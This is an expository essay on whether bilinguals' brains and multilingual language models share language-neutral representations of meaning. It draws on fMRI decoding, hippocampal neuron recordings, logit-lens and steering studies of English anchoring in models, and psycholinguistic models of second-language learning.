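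Bilinguals' behaviour suggests that their two languages share meanings, though not completely. Chen (2024), in *Modeling the Structure of the Human Semantic System*, cites evidence that learning a second language slows people's responses to false cognates, words that look alike in two languages but mean different things. Fully separate languages would not interfere like this. But Van de Putte, De Baene and colleagues (2018), in *Neural overlap of L1 and L2 semantic representations across visual and auditory*, describe an experiment in which English–Spanish bilinguals memorised lists of related words and later sometimes "recognised" related words that had not been on the lists. They made this mistake more often when the test was in the same language as the list. The language of the test should not have mattered if they remembered only meanings.

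### Decoding words across languages

The simplest brain test is decoding across languages. Researchers train a program to identify words from brain activity in one language, then test it on the other without letting it adjust, so the test requires the two languages to share coordinates. In the earlier example, a program trained on language A would identify (0, 1), language B's pattern for "cat", as "car". But translations don't have to produce identical patterns. A word's pattern only has to be closer to its translation's pattern than to those of other words, as in the inequality of Wu and colleagues.

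Correia and colleagues (2014), in *Brain-based translation*, used this method with four short animal names that bilinguals heard in both languages. Decoding across languages worked in the left ATL and on the inner side of the right ATL, which the researchers took as evidence for hub regions. Because all four words named animals, a region that only separates broad categories, such as animals and tools, could not have produced the result. But four words is a small sample, and a region that represented only the animals' size might have produced the same result.

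Decoding also worked in the left angular gyrus, the main alternative location for the hub, and in visual areas at the back of the brain, so the results aren't specific to the ATL either.

Van de Putte and colleagues compared three tasks in the same 22 Dutch–French bilinguals, 13 of whom had learned both languages from birth. The participants read words and judged whether each thing was animate, listened to words and judged whether each thing was bigger than a football, and named pictures. The tasks used ten concepts, so guessing the concept would be right 10% of the time. The researchers chose translations with no overlap in spelling or sound, such as "paard" and "cheval" for horse. For naming, they used a different picture of each thing in each language.

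| Study | Task | Where decoding across languages worked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correia and colleagues | Listening | ATL on both sides, left angular gyrus, left touch area, right upper temporal lobe, right insula, visual areas |
| Van de Putte and colleagues | Listening | Movement and touch areas, cerebellum, right rolandic operculum |
| Van de Putte and colleagues | Reading | Movement and touch areas, cerebellum, right rolandic operculum, visual areas, left frontal lobe, right precuneus |
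| Van de Putte and colleagues | Naming pictures | Visual areas, fusiform gyrus, lower temporal lobe, extending into the left hippocampus |

We can probably learn little about concepts from the movement and touch areas. Participants used the same button for the same answer in both languages, so they would always respond to a horse with, for example, the left finger. If five of the ten concepts were animate, a program that detected only the button press in the reading task could narrow the ten concepts to five and guess correctly 20% of the time. Van de Putte and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Without those areas, the only one left in the listening task is the right rolandic operculum, which earlier research links mainly to speech sounds.

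None of this study's results were centred in the ATL, even in the listening task, although Correia and colleagues had found an ATL result when people listened to words. The lack of an ATL result is weak evidence against a hub there, because this study's scanner measured the signal 28 milliseconds after each pulse, when little of it may remain in the ventral ATL.

The most demanding test changed both the language and the task. For example, a program trained on brain activity recorded while people named a picture in Dutch had to identify the concept when they read the French word. This test comes closest to the original theory, because a hub should respond similarly to a picture of a horse and to any word for it. Decoding worked only between naming and reading, and only in the left lingual gyrus, a visual area. Decoding between listening and either of the other tasks failed in every area, even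 with a more lenient statistical threshold.

Van de Putte and colleagues suggest that the lingual gyrus may help integrate meaning across languages and modalities. A simpler explanation is that people who read "cheval" picture a horse, which would activate visual areas much as a real picture does. The researchers also propose mental imagery to explain why visual areas appear in the reading and naming results. The experiment did not find a region that worked across languages and all three tasks.

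### Depth of processing and silent translation

Whether decoding works may depend on how much the task makes people think about meaning. *Neurocognitive mechanisms supporting the generalization of concepts across languages*, a 2021 fMRI study of people processing written words, identifies depth of processing as a key factor in whether patterns for meanings generalise from one language to the other. A reader who only checks a word's letters has little reason to retrieve the concept. But shallow processing can't easily explain why the ATL is missing from the results of Van de Putte and colleagues, since people can't judge whether a thing is animate or bigger than a football without knowing what it is.

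Decoding across languages could also succeed without a language-neutral concept. A Dutch speaker who reads "cheval" might silently translate it into "paard", and the program would then detect the Dutch word both times. *Lexical Representations of the Native and Second Languages During L2 Word Reading* makes this more plausible, because it found that when Chinese–English bilinguals read English words, their brain activity also contained information about the corresponding Chinese words. The Chinese words were more clearly represented when the task concerned the meaning of the English words, and the English words were more clearly represented when the task concerned the words themselves. A task about meaning might therefore improve decoding across languages partly by encouraging people to translate.

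The choice of concepts may also have helped, since all ten in the study by Van de Putte and colleagues were concrete. According to one group of theories, concrete words such as "apple" share more of their meaning with their translations than abstract words such as "justice" do. Lamarre, Chen and Deniz (2025), in *Concreteness Shapes Semantic Representations in Bilingual Brains*, point out that most support for this idea comes from behavioural studies and carefully controlled materials. They tested it with brain recordings of bilinguals reading whole stories.

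### Overlap in speech sounds and grammar

Bilinguals' two languages also overlap in the brain in ways that have little to do with meaning. *Shared and language-specific phonological processing in the human temporal lobe* reports recordings from electrodes in eight highly proficient Spanish–English bilinguals listening to speech. The way activity depended on speech sounds was significantly correlated between the languages at 64 of 67 electrodes. Most of the electrodes that responded to speech were in the superior temporal gyrus, which would be part of a spoke in the hub-and-spoke model.

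The two languages also seem to share brain activity for grammar. In *A Shared Neural Mechanism for Abstract Grammatical Computations across Languages in Bilinguals*, Spanish–English bilinguals changed the form of words to express features such as number and tense. They used the same network in the left frontal and temporal lobes for both languages, and the pattern of activity extended to made-up words, which have no established meaning. A study of concepts therefore has to remove the effects of sounds and other features of the words.

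### The same stories in English and Chinese

Chen's study did this with long stretches of ordinary language. Six native Mandarin speakers who had started learning English between ages 2 and 11 read eleven autobiographical stories in English and in a professional Chinese translation. The words appeared one at a time, each for as long as it took to say in a spoken recording. Each participant read for more than two hours in each language. Chen and colleagues published the study in *PNAS* in 2026. Gallant Lab's *Bilingual language processing relies on shared semantic representations* (2026) summarises it and gives the same main conclusions as the thesis.

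Chen fitted a separate encoding model for each language on ten stories and tested it on the eleventh. The features came from FastText, which represents each word as 300 numbers. The English and Chinese versions of FastText have different coordinates, so Chen used versions that other researchers had rotated to bring translations close together. Because both languages then shared the same coordinates, any remaining difference between the two models' weights should come from the brain. Before fitting the models, Chen removed activity that could be predicted from the words' appearance, speech sounds, length or rate of presentation.

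For both languages, the models predicted activity best in the temporal, parietal and prefrontal cortex on both sides of the brain. Predictions were more accurate for Chinese, the participants' first language. Within each participant, the two languages' accuracy maps had a correlation of between 0.19 and 0.49, so accuracy at individual voxels differed considerably between the languages, even though the broad regions were the same.

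Chen sorted the voxels by their weights into five groups to find out whether they also responded to similar meanings. The groups responded most to words about family, communication, thinking, places, or numbers and names. In maps averaged over the participants, 81% of the points that the models predicted well belonged to the same group in both languages, with a range of 71% to 87% for individual participants. The weights from one language also predicted activity in the other. Guo, Hu and colleagues reanalysed these recordings and found that distances between events in the stories were correlated across the two languages.

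Five groups are a coarse measure. A voxel could move from preferring grandparents to preferring weddings without leaving the family group. Chen therefore also measured how each voxel's weights changed from Chinese to English:

shift = β(English) / |β(English)| − β(Chinese) / |β(Chinese)|,

where β is the list of 300 weights. Dividing by the length of each list removes differences in how strongly the voxel responds, so only its preferences count. Suppose that there are only two features, one for actions and one for numbers, and that a voxel has the weights (0.8, 0.6) in English and (0.6, 0.8) in Chinese. The shift is (0.2, −0.2), towards actions in English, and its length is 0.28. Identical preferences would give a length of 0, unrelated ones 1.41 and opposite ones 2.

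Chen reports the direction of the shifts instead of their average length, which would overstate the true change because noise in the recordings makes two sets of weights differ even if the brain's preferences are identical. The 81% agreement suggests that most of the shifts are too small to move a voxel into another group. Noise may also explain some of the 19% that did change groups.

Chen looked for a direction of change that was consistent across voxels and participants, to separate real shifts from noise. The strongest such direction ran from words about numbers and collections, such as "three" and "both", to words about actions and relationships, such as "leave" and "boyfriend". In areas that preferred words about family, communication or thinking, preferences shifted towards actions and relationships in English. In areas that preferred places, or numbers and names, they shifted towards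 numbers in English. For example, one voxel in the parietal lobe preferred places in both languages, but leaned towards words like "four" in English and "moving" in Chinese.

The shift is unlikely to come from FastText alone. Known mismatches between the English and Chinese versions of FastText explained less of it, and Chen found a broadly similar direction using layer 9 of multilingual BERT. The direction in each area was consistent across participants, with one exception. But Chinese was the first language of all six participants, so the shift could come from reading a second language rather than from reading English in particular. If the languages themselves are the cause, native English speakers who have learned Chinese should show the same shifts, not the reverse.

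These shifts also matter for the account of Dumas and colleagues, in which a hidden state is the sum of a concept part and a language part. If a brain worked this way, reading English might raise or lower a voxel's activity by the same amount for every word. Chen would not have detected this, because the analysis set each voxel's average activity in every story to zero. The shifts mean that language changes the response to some words more than to others, so subtracting a fixed English part could not remove the effect.

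The study gives little information about the location of a hub. The scanner measured the signal 35 milliseconds after each pulse, even later than in the study by Van de Putte and colleagues. When averaging by region, Chen also combined the temporal pole with eight other temporal areas, including some that process sound.

### Single neurons in the hippocampus

To measure brain activity at a finer scale than voxels, Yan and colleagues recorded individual neurons in bilinguals (*Cell*, 2026). Surgeons sometimes place thin electrodes in the brains of people with severe epilepsy to find where seizures begin, and researchers can use the same electrodes to record neurons if the patients agree (Yan, 2026, *The tower that never fell*).

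The four participants had learned English and Spanish by about age five and used both every day. The electrodes recorded hundreds of neurons in the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe best known for its role in memory. The participants listened to matched stories and podcasts in both languages, read short phrases aloud, and had unscripted conversations with native speakers. An earlier paper, *Single neuron recordings of bilinguals performing in a continuous recognition memory task*, also examined the hippocampus in Spanish–English bilinguals, but used lists of separate words that participants had to recognise.

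Yan and colleagues first looked for neurons that respond in the same way to a word and its translation. Only a few in every hundred did, for instance by firing strongly for both "friends" and "amigos" and weakly for both "and" and "y". Most neurons preferred quite different meanings in the two languages.

The researchers then represented each word as a point in space, based on the activity of all the neurons together, and compared the distances between points. Words that were close together in English had translations that were close together in Spanish. According to Baylor College of Medicine's *Scientists discover how the brain represents meaning across different languages*, this remained true when the researchers left out the few neurons with matching responses. The two languages therefore shared a geometry, and the same neurons contributed to it to nearly the same degree in both, although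 most individual neurons didn't respond in matching ways to a word and its translation.

Yan describes the difference between the languages as a rotation of the "readout axes", the directions in the space of neural activity along which meaning varies. An example with two neurons shows how this could work. The first two columns give each neuron's activity relative to its average. "Gato" and "coche" are Spanish for cat and car.

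| Word | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | English readout | Spanish readout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| car | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| gato | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| coche | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The English readout is half the sum of the two neurons' activity, and the Spanish readout is half the difference. "Cat" and "car" are as far apart as "gato" and "coche", and both neurons contribute equally in both languages. But a brain area that uses the English readout receives no signal from Spanish words, so "gato" would not make it respond as if the person had heard "cat". The abstract of *Shared neural geometries for bilingual semantic representations*, an earlier version of the paper, suggests that different readouts may help prevent interference between languages. This is a hypothesis, because measuring the axes doesn't show which signals other brain areas use, or whether people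 with more similar axes confuse their languages more often.

The same abstract concludes that the hippocampus contains a language-independent model of meaning. The distances are independent of language, but the activity itself is not. In the table, no single readout responds to cat in both languages. A brain area that used the concept of a cat regardless of language would have to combine the two readouts and learn which Spanish direction corresponds to which English one. A hub in the original theory would not require this, because every input for the same thing leads to much the same state.

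Shared geometry doesn't prove there is a single store of meanings either, because separately trained versions of BERT also developed it. Finding that the same neurons contribute to both languages rules out two separate groups of cells, but those neurons could still carry two distinct codes at once, as in the table.

The hippocampus is also not the proposed hub. It is traditionally associated with memory for particular events, which people with semantic dementia keep. The shared geometry there could come from the ATL or any other area that sends information to the hippocampus. Recording single neurons in the ventral ATL during the same tasks would test this directly. If that area is a hub for languages as well as senses, many more of its neurons should have matching responses to translations than the few percent that Yan and colleagues found.

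### The same analysis in multilingual BERT

Yan and colleagues compared the recorded neurons with multilingual BERT. Words that were close together in the participants' neural activity also tended to be close together in the model, in both English and Spanish. As in the hippocampus, the two languages shared a geometry in the model but had different readout axes. Yan and colleagues also report that the model relied more on the form of words, such as the letters that "universe" and "universo" have in common, whereas the neurons seemed to depend more on meaning.

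This appears to conflict with evidence that multilingual models have shared coordinates. Chen tested multilingual BERT on 450 English sentences and their Chinese translations, in which people had marked corresponding words. In layer 9 of the model's 12 layers, these words had clearly higher cosine similarity than random pairs. The encoding studies of *The Little Prince* also relied on shared coordinates when they replaced one language's text with another's.

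Both findings can be true if the rotation is only partial. In the two-neuron example, the Spanish axis is at 90 degrees to the English one, so "gato" has a cosine of 0 with both "cat" and "car". If the angle were 60 degrees, "gato" would have a cosine of 0.5 with "cat" and −0.5 with "car". The model would then have different readout axes for the two languages and still pass the test of Wu and colleagues. The size of the angle is therefore more informative than whether the axes differ at all. The angle may also vary between layers and models, and multilingual BERT is older and smaller than the models that Wu and colleagues and Dumas and colleagues studied.

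### Comparing voxels, neurons and hidden states

Chen found that most voxels prefer similar meanings in two languages, whereas Yan and colleagues found that most neurons do not. The studies differ in brain area, in the pair of languages and in how the participants learned them, so any of these could explain the discrepancy. But the results would be compatible even if both came from the same area. Suppose that every neuron's response to a word consists of a part that all neurons in the voxel share in both languages, with variance s, and a part specific to that neuron and language, with variance v. If the specific parts are independent, the correlation between a voxel's average responses to words and to their translations is

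r = s / (s + v/n),

where n is the number of neurons. With s = 0.04 and v = 1, a single neuron has a correlation of only 0.04 between the two languages. An average over 1,000 neurons has a correlation of 0.98, because the specific parts almost cancel out. An fMRI study could then report shared coordinates where hardly any neuron responds in the same way to both languages.

This affects how one compares brains with models. Wu and colleagues calculate cosines from every entry of the hidden state, without first averaging thousands of entries, so their measure is closer to comparing individual neurons than to Chen's comparison of voxels. On that measure, the models and the hippocampus match in shared location and shared geometry but differ in shared coordinates. In several models, Dumas and colleagues could average the states for one concept over five languages and insert the result directly.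 In the table, by contrast, averaging the patterns for "cat" and "gato" produces (1, 0), and each readout gives only half its usual signal.

At the coarser scale of voxels, the results fit language models better. Chen found that most preferences are shared but some change with the language. Similarly, Lindsey and colleagues found that most of the features they grouped as multilingual in Claude 3.5 Haiku were active in all three languages, but their importance differed. The decoding studies also found shared coordinates between voxel patterns, but they disagree on where these patterns are, and the test across languages and tasks did not implicate the ATL.

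### What brain damage in bilinguals could show

Recordings can show that a brain area contains information about both languages, but not that understanding either language depends on it. Researchers can test for that dependence by studying bilinguals with semantic dementia. If one hub serves both languages, a person who is losing the concept of an orange should have trouble with the word in both languages, with a picture of an orange, and with knowing to peel the fruit.

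In semantic dementia, a person's two languages could decline at different speeds even if both depend on the same damaged hub. Familiar knowledge lasts longest, and people often know the words of their second language less well, so they could lose more of those words at first. A fair comparison would use words that are equally familiar to the patient in both languages and check whether the patient has trouble with the same concepts in both languages and with pictures. If a patient had trouble only with words in the second language, the damage would probably have affected those words rather than the concepts.

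Other kinds of brain damage can affect one language more than the other. Chen cites reports of patients whose injuries harmed their knowledge of concepts in one language but spared it in another. *Selective deficit of second language* describes an Arabic–Hebrew bilingual with such a deficit and presents two views of it. One is that both languages depend on a single representation in the brain. The other is that they depend at least partly on different areas, so a patient may recover one language and not the other.

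These cases are consistent with a shared hub. A patient who understands the Arabic word for an orange but fails with the Hebrew word must still have the concept. The patient may have lost the connection between the Hebrew word and the concept, or have difficulty selecting the right word, as people with semantic aphasia do. *Semantic Processing in Bilingual Aphasia* notes that when healthy bilinguals name pictures, related concepts interfere similarly in both languages, which suggests that the processes for selecting knowledge do not depend on the language being used.

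## Whether brains, like models, favour one dominant language

Most language models learn from far more English than any other language, and most bilinguals know one of their languages better than the other. In models, this imbalance pulls middle-layer states towards words of the dominant language, an effect called anchoring. In the brain theory, the hub favours no kind of input, so language models might depart from the theory here. But anchoring would distinguish models from brains only if bilingual brains don't also represent meaning in a way that favours their dominant language.

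### English words in the middle layers

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) found anchoring in Llama-2, whose training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. In one task, which involved no English, they gave the model four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, such as "fleur", to translate. They chose Chinese words that are single tokens in Llama-2's vocabulary and have single-token English equivalents, so the logit lens gave a probability for the answer in each language.

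In the first half of the layers, neither the English word "flower" nor its Chinese equivalent had a noticeable probability. The probability of the English word rose sharply around the middle. The Chinese word overtook it only towards the end, rising steeply in the last five layers. The same sequence appeared in models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and when the model had to fill a gap in a Chinese sentence.

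When Llama-2 only had to repeat a Chinese word, however, the probability of Chinese rose alongside that of English. In most of the other languages, English still rose first. Wendler and colleagues suspect that the model's vocabulary is the reason. All their Chinese test words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian. Part of the detour through English may therefore come from how a model splits words into tokens and have little to do with meaning.

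Lists of translated words are also unusual text, but Wu and colleagues tested Llama-3 on prose, using the openings of 1,000 Chinese Wikipedia passages. They measured whether the model's hidden states were closer to the next Chinese token or to the first token of its English translation. From layer 17 to layer 31, out of 32, the hidden states were closer to the English token.

Their second test did not depend on particular translations. Using a large collection of web text, they estimated how strongly each token indicates each language, and combined this with the logit lens:

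p(language | h) ∝ Σ p(language | token) × p(token | h),

where h is the hidden state and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The token "the", for example, counts almost entirely towards English. On 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, English dominated the middle layers of the two Llama models even when the text was Chinese. In Baichuan-2, trained mostly on Chinese, the pattern reversed, and English sentences led to middle-layer states closer to Chinese tokens. The anchor therefore depends on the training text and not on anything special about English. A modest majority may be enough, since Guo, Wu and Yiu estimate that about 55% of Baichuan-2's training text was Chinese.

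BLOOM, trained on a more balanced mixture of languages, had no clearly dominant language in its middle layers. The tokens closest to its hidden states were mostly symbols without a clear meaning. Its representations of translated text still converge, so a shared space doesn't need a dominant language. Harrasse and colleagues found similar evidence in small models, whose shared space did not depend on how much of the training data was English.

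BLOOM is a poor example of a hub without a dominant language, though, because it performed near chance at identifying who did what to whom. A more capable multilingual model would be better evidence.

Anchoring is also less clear outside natural languages. When a model was about to complete a sum, the English number word and the digit had similar probabilities until about layer 25, after which the digit dominated. English number words were close to the hidden states, but anchoring requires them to be closer than the digits were.

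### Two explanations for anchoring

One explanation is that the model converts a Chinese text into English, works out the continuation in English, and converts the result back into Chinese. The other is that the middle layers represent concepts in a language-neutral form that lies closer to English output words than to Chinese ones. Wendler and colleagues favour the second explanation and attribute the bias to the huge amount of English in the training text.

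The logit lens would show English in either case. Suppose that a hidden state has two entries. The first represents the concept of a flower, and the second represents the language, with negative values for English and positive values for Chinese. In the table of output words, "flower" is (1, −0.5) and the Chinese word is (0.6, 0.8). English has the larger concept entry because the model has had more practice with the English word. Multiplying each hidden state by these rows gives the following scores:

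| Hidden state | Score for "flower" | Score for the Chinese word |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral concept (3, 0) | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Concept in English (3, −1) | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| Concept in Chinese (3, 2) | 2.0 | 3.4 |

If these were the only two words, the neutral state would give "flower" a probability of 77%, although it contains no English, and the state that does contain English would give it 92%. In a real model, nobody knows in advance how large a lead the English word should have in a neutral state, so the size of the lead can't show whether a state contains English either.

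Wendler and colleagues therefore also measured how much of a hidden state is relevant to the choice of the next word. They called this token energy and defined it by

E² = average squared cosine between h and the output words / average squared cosine between pairs of output words.

A typical output word would score about 1. In the largest Llama-2 model, middle-layer states scored only about 0.2, even while English dominated. The score rose to about 0.3 in the last ten layers, where Chinese became dominant. Most of a middle-layer state therefore points in directions that hardly affect the next word and that the logit lens ignores. These directions could store the context, the required output language or details of the concept.

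The low token energy shows that a middle-layer state contains much more than an English word, but the rest, which the logit lens ignores, could also contain information specific to English. The experiment in which Dumas and colleagues averaged a concept's states over five languages doesn't establish that the states are language-neutral either. English was not among the five, but the average would still work if the model had converted all five inputs into English.

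### Newer tests

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argue for the first explanation. They had four models write sentences in languages other than English and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the layers before the output. The Mandarin figures are the most reliable because Mandarin and English have no identically spelled words to produce false matches. The English equivalent appeared for 71% of Mandarin words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, which was trained on 23 languages, more than any of the other models.

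English equivalents appeared more often for nouns and verbs than for words such as articles and prepositions. Schut and colleagues conclude that models use English to choose the words that carry meaning. But a language-neutral concept space would produce much the same pattern. English and French speakers share the concept of a lake, whereas the French article "le" mostly serves French grammar, so an English counterpart would be less likely to appear.

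Schut and colleagues' steering experiment is stronger evidence because it measures what the models do. They added one vector to the hidden states to make a model write about a topic, such as animals, and a second to keep it in the desired language. Topic vectors made from English text generally worked best, even better than those made from text in the output language. They argue that if the space were universal, vectors from every language would work about equally well.

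However, a model that performs best in English may represent topics more precisely in English. A vector made from Dutch sentences would then contain more noise and work less well, even if the space itself favoured no language. Making the vectors from many more sentences in each language would show whether English's advantage disappears as the noise averages out.

Researchers also find more or less English depending on their method. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, compared three methods on the same hidden states. One was the logit lens, and another was the tuned lens, which first applies a learned correction so that a middle layer better predicts the model's final output. The third treats each language's hidden states at a given layer as a cloud of points and calculates which cloud a new state most likely belongs to.

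The logit lens showed the most English, while the other two methods showed more of the language of the task. In Llama-3.1, from halfway to three quarters of the way through the layers, the logit lens still showed a strong preference for English, while the cloud method already showed a preference for the language of the prompt. In Apertus, one of the most multilingual models in the study, both methods showed a low probability for English in the late layers.

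Bayazit and colleagues say they can't determine which method is right, because there is no independent way to observe a model's internal language. The tuned lens may understate English, since it learns to predict the final word, which is not English. Wendler and colleagues avoided it for this reason. The other two results could both be right. A hidden state could keep a trace of its Turkish source text, which would place it in the Turkish cloud, and still be closest to English output words.

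In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) changed the hidden states in three models instead of only reading them. They looked for passages that a model translated well between one pair of languages but poorly between another, for example from Hindi into English but not from Kashmiri into Chinese. They copied the last token's state from the successful run into the unsuccessful one, one layer at a time. To separate the language from the content, they also tried states from unrelated passages and averages over many passages.

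In Gemma 3, copying in a state from a translation into English at layer 16 of 34 made the model switch to English. A state from an unrelated passage worked just as well, so the switch did not depend on the content. Content began to transfer one layer later. On a four-choice reading test, copying in the state from the same question in a language the model handled better gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. States from unrelated questions left accuracy near the 25% expected from guessing. When the copied state came from a translation into a language other than English, the model switched language less often, and mostly at layers 22 to 24. These changes came in the same order in Qwen3.5 and Llama 3.1, although the stages were harder to separate in Llama.

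Qian and Scherrer conclude that the models start with English as a default, then add the content and finally set the output language. Neither explanation quite fits this order. If a model formulated its answer in English words, the language and the content should appear together, and if its concepts were merely close to English words, English should not come first. The model may instead represent the concept separately and keep English as a provisional output language.

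But in the runs that caused the early switch, the prompt included an explicit request for English. The experiment therefore shows that a request for English takes effect earlier than a request for, say, Swedish. It is weaker evidence that the model starts from English when the request is for another language. The researchers report that the logit lens shows the same order without any intervention, but that evidence again depends on how the logit lens is interpreted.

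Models that write out their reasoning before they answer also differ in how early in their layers they shift towards English. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), a case study of Japanese, applied the logit lens to the first token of the reasoning. Qwen-3 shifted towards English in earlier layers than Swallow and CAT-Thinking did. The paper presents this as only suggestive evidence. The analysis also could not separate Japanese from Chinese because they share many characters, so it compared English tokens with all other tokens combined.

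There is strong evidence that representations in the middle layers of English-dominated models lie close to English words, but weaker evidence that these models work in English. The preference for English is smaller in models with more multilingual training.

### How people reach meaning in a second language

Psychologists proposed something similar to anchoring in people long before large language models existed. In Judith Kroll and Erika Stewart's revised hierarchical model (1994), a bilingual has a store of L1 words, a smaller store of L2 words and a single store of concepts. An adult who starts learning a second language already has an L1 word for almost every concept, so an English speaker may learn "manzana" as a translation of "apple". "Manzana" then brings to mind the English word, which leads to the concept. As the learner becomes more proficient, the direct link from "manzana" to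 the concept grows stronger and the learner relies less on the English word.

Kroll and Stewart based the model partly on an experiment in which fluent Dutch–English bilinguals translated lists of words. Some lists grouped the words by category, such as fruits, and others mixed them. Grouping slowed translation from Dutch into English, presumably because the related concepts competed. It did not slow translation from English into Dutch, which was also faster overall. Kroll and Stewart inferred that people translate into their second language through meaning, but can translate into their first language through a direct link between the words.

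Later experiments cast doubt on this asymmetry. Wouter Duyck and Marc Brysbaert (2004) found that Dutch–French bilinguals took longer to translate words for larger numbers than for smaller ones, in both directions. A number's size is part of its meaning, so even translation into the L1 seems to involve meaning. In a 2010 review, Brysbaert and Duyck argued that L2 words have stronger links to meaning than the model allows, and that there is little evidence for two separate word stores. They added that strong direct links between translations could make words harder to recognise. Kroll and colleagues replied that year that the model was about how people produce and translate words, not how they recognise them, and defended its account of how learners develop.

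Brain-wave recordings suggest that bilinguals can activate their first language while reading in their second without using it to reach the meaning. In a 2007 experiment by Guillaume Thierry and Yan Jing Wu, Chinese–English bilinguals judged whether pairs of English words were related in meaning. Some pairs, such as "train" and "ham", have Chinese translations that share a character. This repetition changed the participants' brain waves, although they saw only English and did not notice it. They had evidently activated the Chinese words, but could have done so after understanding the English ones.

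Taomei Guo and colleagues (2012) asked relatively proficient Chinese–English bilinguals to decide whether a Chinese word was the correct translation of an English one. Some wrong answers resembled the correct Chinese word in form, and others were related to it in meaning. The researchers concluded from the timing of brain responses that participants retrieved the English word's meaning before its Chinese translation. The study did not include beginners, who may still depend on translation.

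How the brain processes meaning in a second language seems to depend more on proficiency than on the age of learning. Isabell Wartenburger and colleagues (2003) compared Italian–German bilinguals who had learned their second language early or late, and who knew it well or less well. When participants judged grammar, late learners' brain activity differed between their two languages, even if they were highly proficient. When they judged meaning, the differences depended more on proficiency. If bilingual brains anchor meaning in a dominant language, this anchoring should therefore be strongest in people who know their second language poorly, but studies of bilingual brains rarely include them.

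### How this differs from anchoring

The revised hierarchical model resembles anchoring in that the better-known language influences how the system handles the other one, and more experience with the weaker language should reduce that influence. But the two describe different steps. In the revised hierarchical model, a learner reads an L2 word, translates it into L1, and gets the meaning from the translation. Both Wendler and colleagues and Wu and colleagues tested the next word, before the language model had produced it. English appears after the language model has determined what should come next but before it has the right word in the output language. The closest human counterpart is a speaker who knows what she wants to say and thinks of the English word before the Spanish one.

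The theories also place the bias in different parts of the system. Anchoring places it in the shared space itself, while Kroll and Stewart's model places it only in the route from L2 words to concepts, which passes through the L1. The concepts in their model belong to neither language, so a brain could work as they describe and still have a neutral hub.

Dependence on a language can also develop differently in people and models. Bayazit and colleagues tracked OLMo-2, a mostly English model, through its training. Using a method based on the logit lens, they found that the share of texts for which a language other than the text's own clearly dominated rose slowly during training. A human learner, by contrast, should become less dependent on the L1 with practice. The difference may arise because OLMo-2 kept receiving mostly English, whereas a learner who improves is usually getting more of the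 L2.

Most people also learn their first language years before their second, so it is hard to tell whether any advantage of the L1 comes from learning it first or from using it more. Developers, by contrast, usually mix all of a model's languages throughout training. *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?* (2026) describes a way to imitate a late bilingual in a language model. The researchers trained models on about 400 million tokens, 75% of them Dutch and the rest English, and presented the Dutch text first in each pass. Each new pass started with Dutch again, so only the first resembled learning English late. Training one model on Dutch first and another on English first, with equal amounts of both, would show whether order alone can create an anchor.

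### What a direct test in the brain would require

No brain study appears to have tested for anchoring directly. The test would need a reference pattern for each word in both languages, for example the brain activity just before a bilingual says "apple" and just before she says "manzana". Researchers would then record her brain while she reads a Spanish sentence that is about to end in "manzana". If her first language is English and her brain has an anchor, her activity should for a short time be more similar to the pattern for "apple":

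sim(activity, pattern for "apple") > sim(activity, pattern for "manzana").

As with the logit lens, a simple comparison could mislead. If "apple" produces a stronger or cleaner pattern because the participant uses the word more often, even activity that favours neither language might match it better. The researchers would need to correct for this. They would also need a method faster than fMRI, since the English stage might last only a fraction of a second. Including people who now use their second language more than their first would help separate the effect of learning a language first from the effect of using it more.

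Existing studies only partly address whether the brain favours a dominant language. The study of Chinese-English bilinguals found information about Chinese words in their brains as they read English. This shows that first-language words can be active during second-language reading, but not that the shared representation of meaning lies closer to those words. Chen found that voxels' preferences shifted somewhat between languages, which doesn't show whether one language served as the reference for the other.

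Yan's recordings from the hippocampus are some evidence against an anchor there, because English and Spanish had different readout axes. If Spanish words were anchored in English, they should have produced a clear signal on the English axes. But the participants had used both languages since early childhood, and such people are among the least likely to have an anchor. An anchor could also exist in another area, such as the ATL.

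### Training language and predictions of brain activity

In the most relevant study of dominant languages and brain recordings, Guo, Wu and Yiu (May 2026) found that LLaMA-2 predicted English listeners' brain activity best and Baichuan2 predicted Chinese listeners' best. According to the abstract, Baichuan2 did worst with English, but its lowest score was for French.

Other models in the study fit the same pattern. As a proportion of the noise ceiling, GPT-2, trained only on English, scored 0.75 for English, 0.35 for Chinese and 0.58 for French. BLOOM scored 0.78, 0.78 and 0.77 for the same languages. The better predictions that English-dominated models make for English speakers' brain activity are therefore not due to English being closer to the form in which brains represent meaning.

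Anchoring could contribute to this result. If LLaMA-2 represents a Chinese story through states close to English words, these states might fit a Chinese listener's concepts less well. But LLaMA-2 may also just be bad at Chinese. The researchers found that models predicted brain activity less well in languages whose text was harder for them to predict, with a correlation of −0.62. LLaMA-2 also splits a Chinese word into 3.8 tokens on average, compared with 1.6 for Baichuan2. BLOOM's even scores fit both explanations, because BLOOM has no clear anchor and also had more balanced training. A better test would use a model that is excellent at Chinese and still has a strong English anchor.

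The researchers suggest that meaning is represented similarly across languages and that most of the variation concerns grammar. Their figures for individual brain regions support this only in part:

| Region | LLaMA-2, English listeners | LLaMA-2, Chinese listeners | Baichuan2, English listeners | Baichuan2, Chinese listeners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lower frontal lobe (linked to grammar) | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.79 |
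| ATL | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Rear temporal lobe (linked to word meaning) | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.90 |

The drop is largest in the frontal region, but LLaMA-2's score also falls between English and Chinese listeners by about a third in the rear temporal lobe and by 44% in the ATL. The model's training language therefore affects the scores even in the regions where one would most expect language-neutral concepts. The paper's discussion, however, describes the rear temporal scores as nearly uniform across models and languages.

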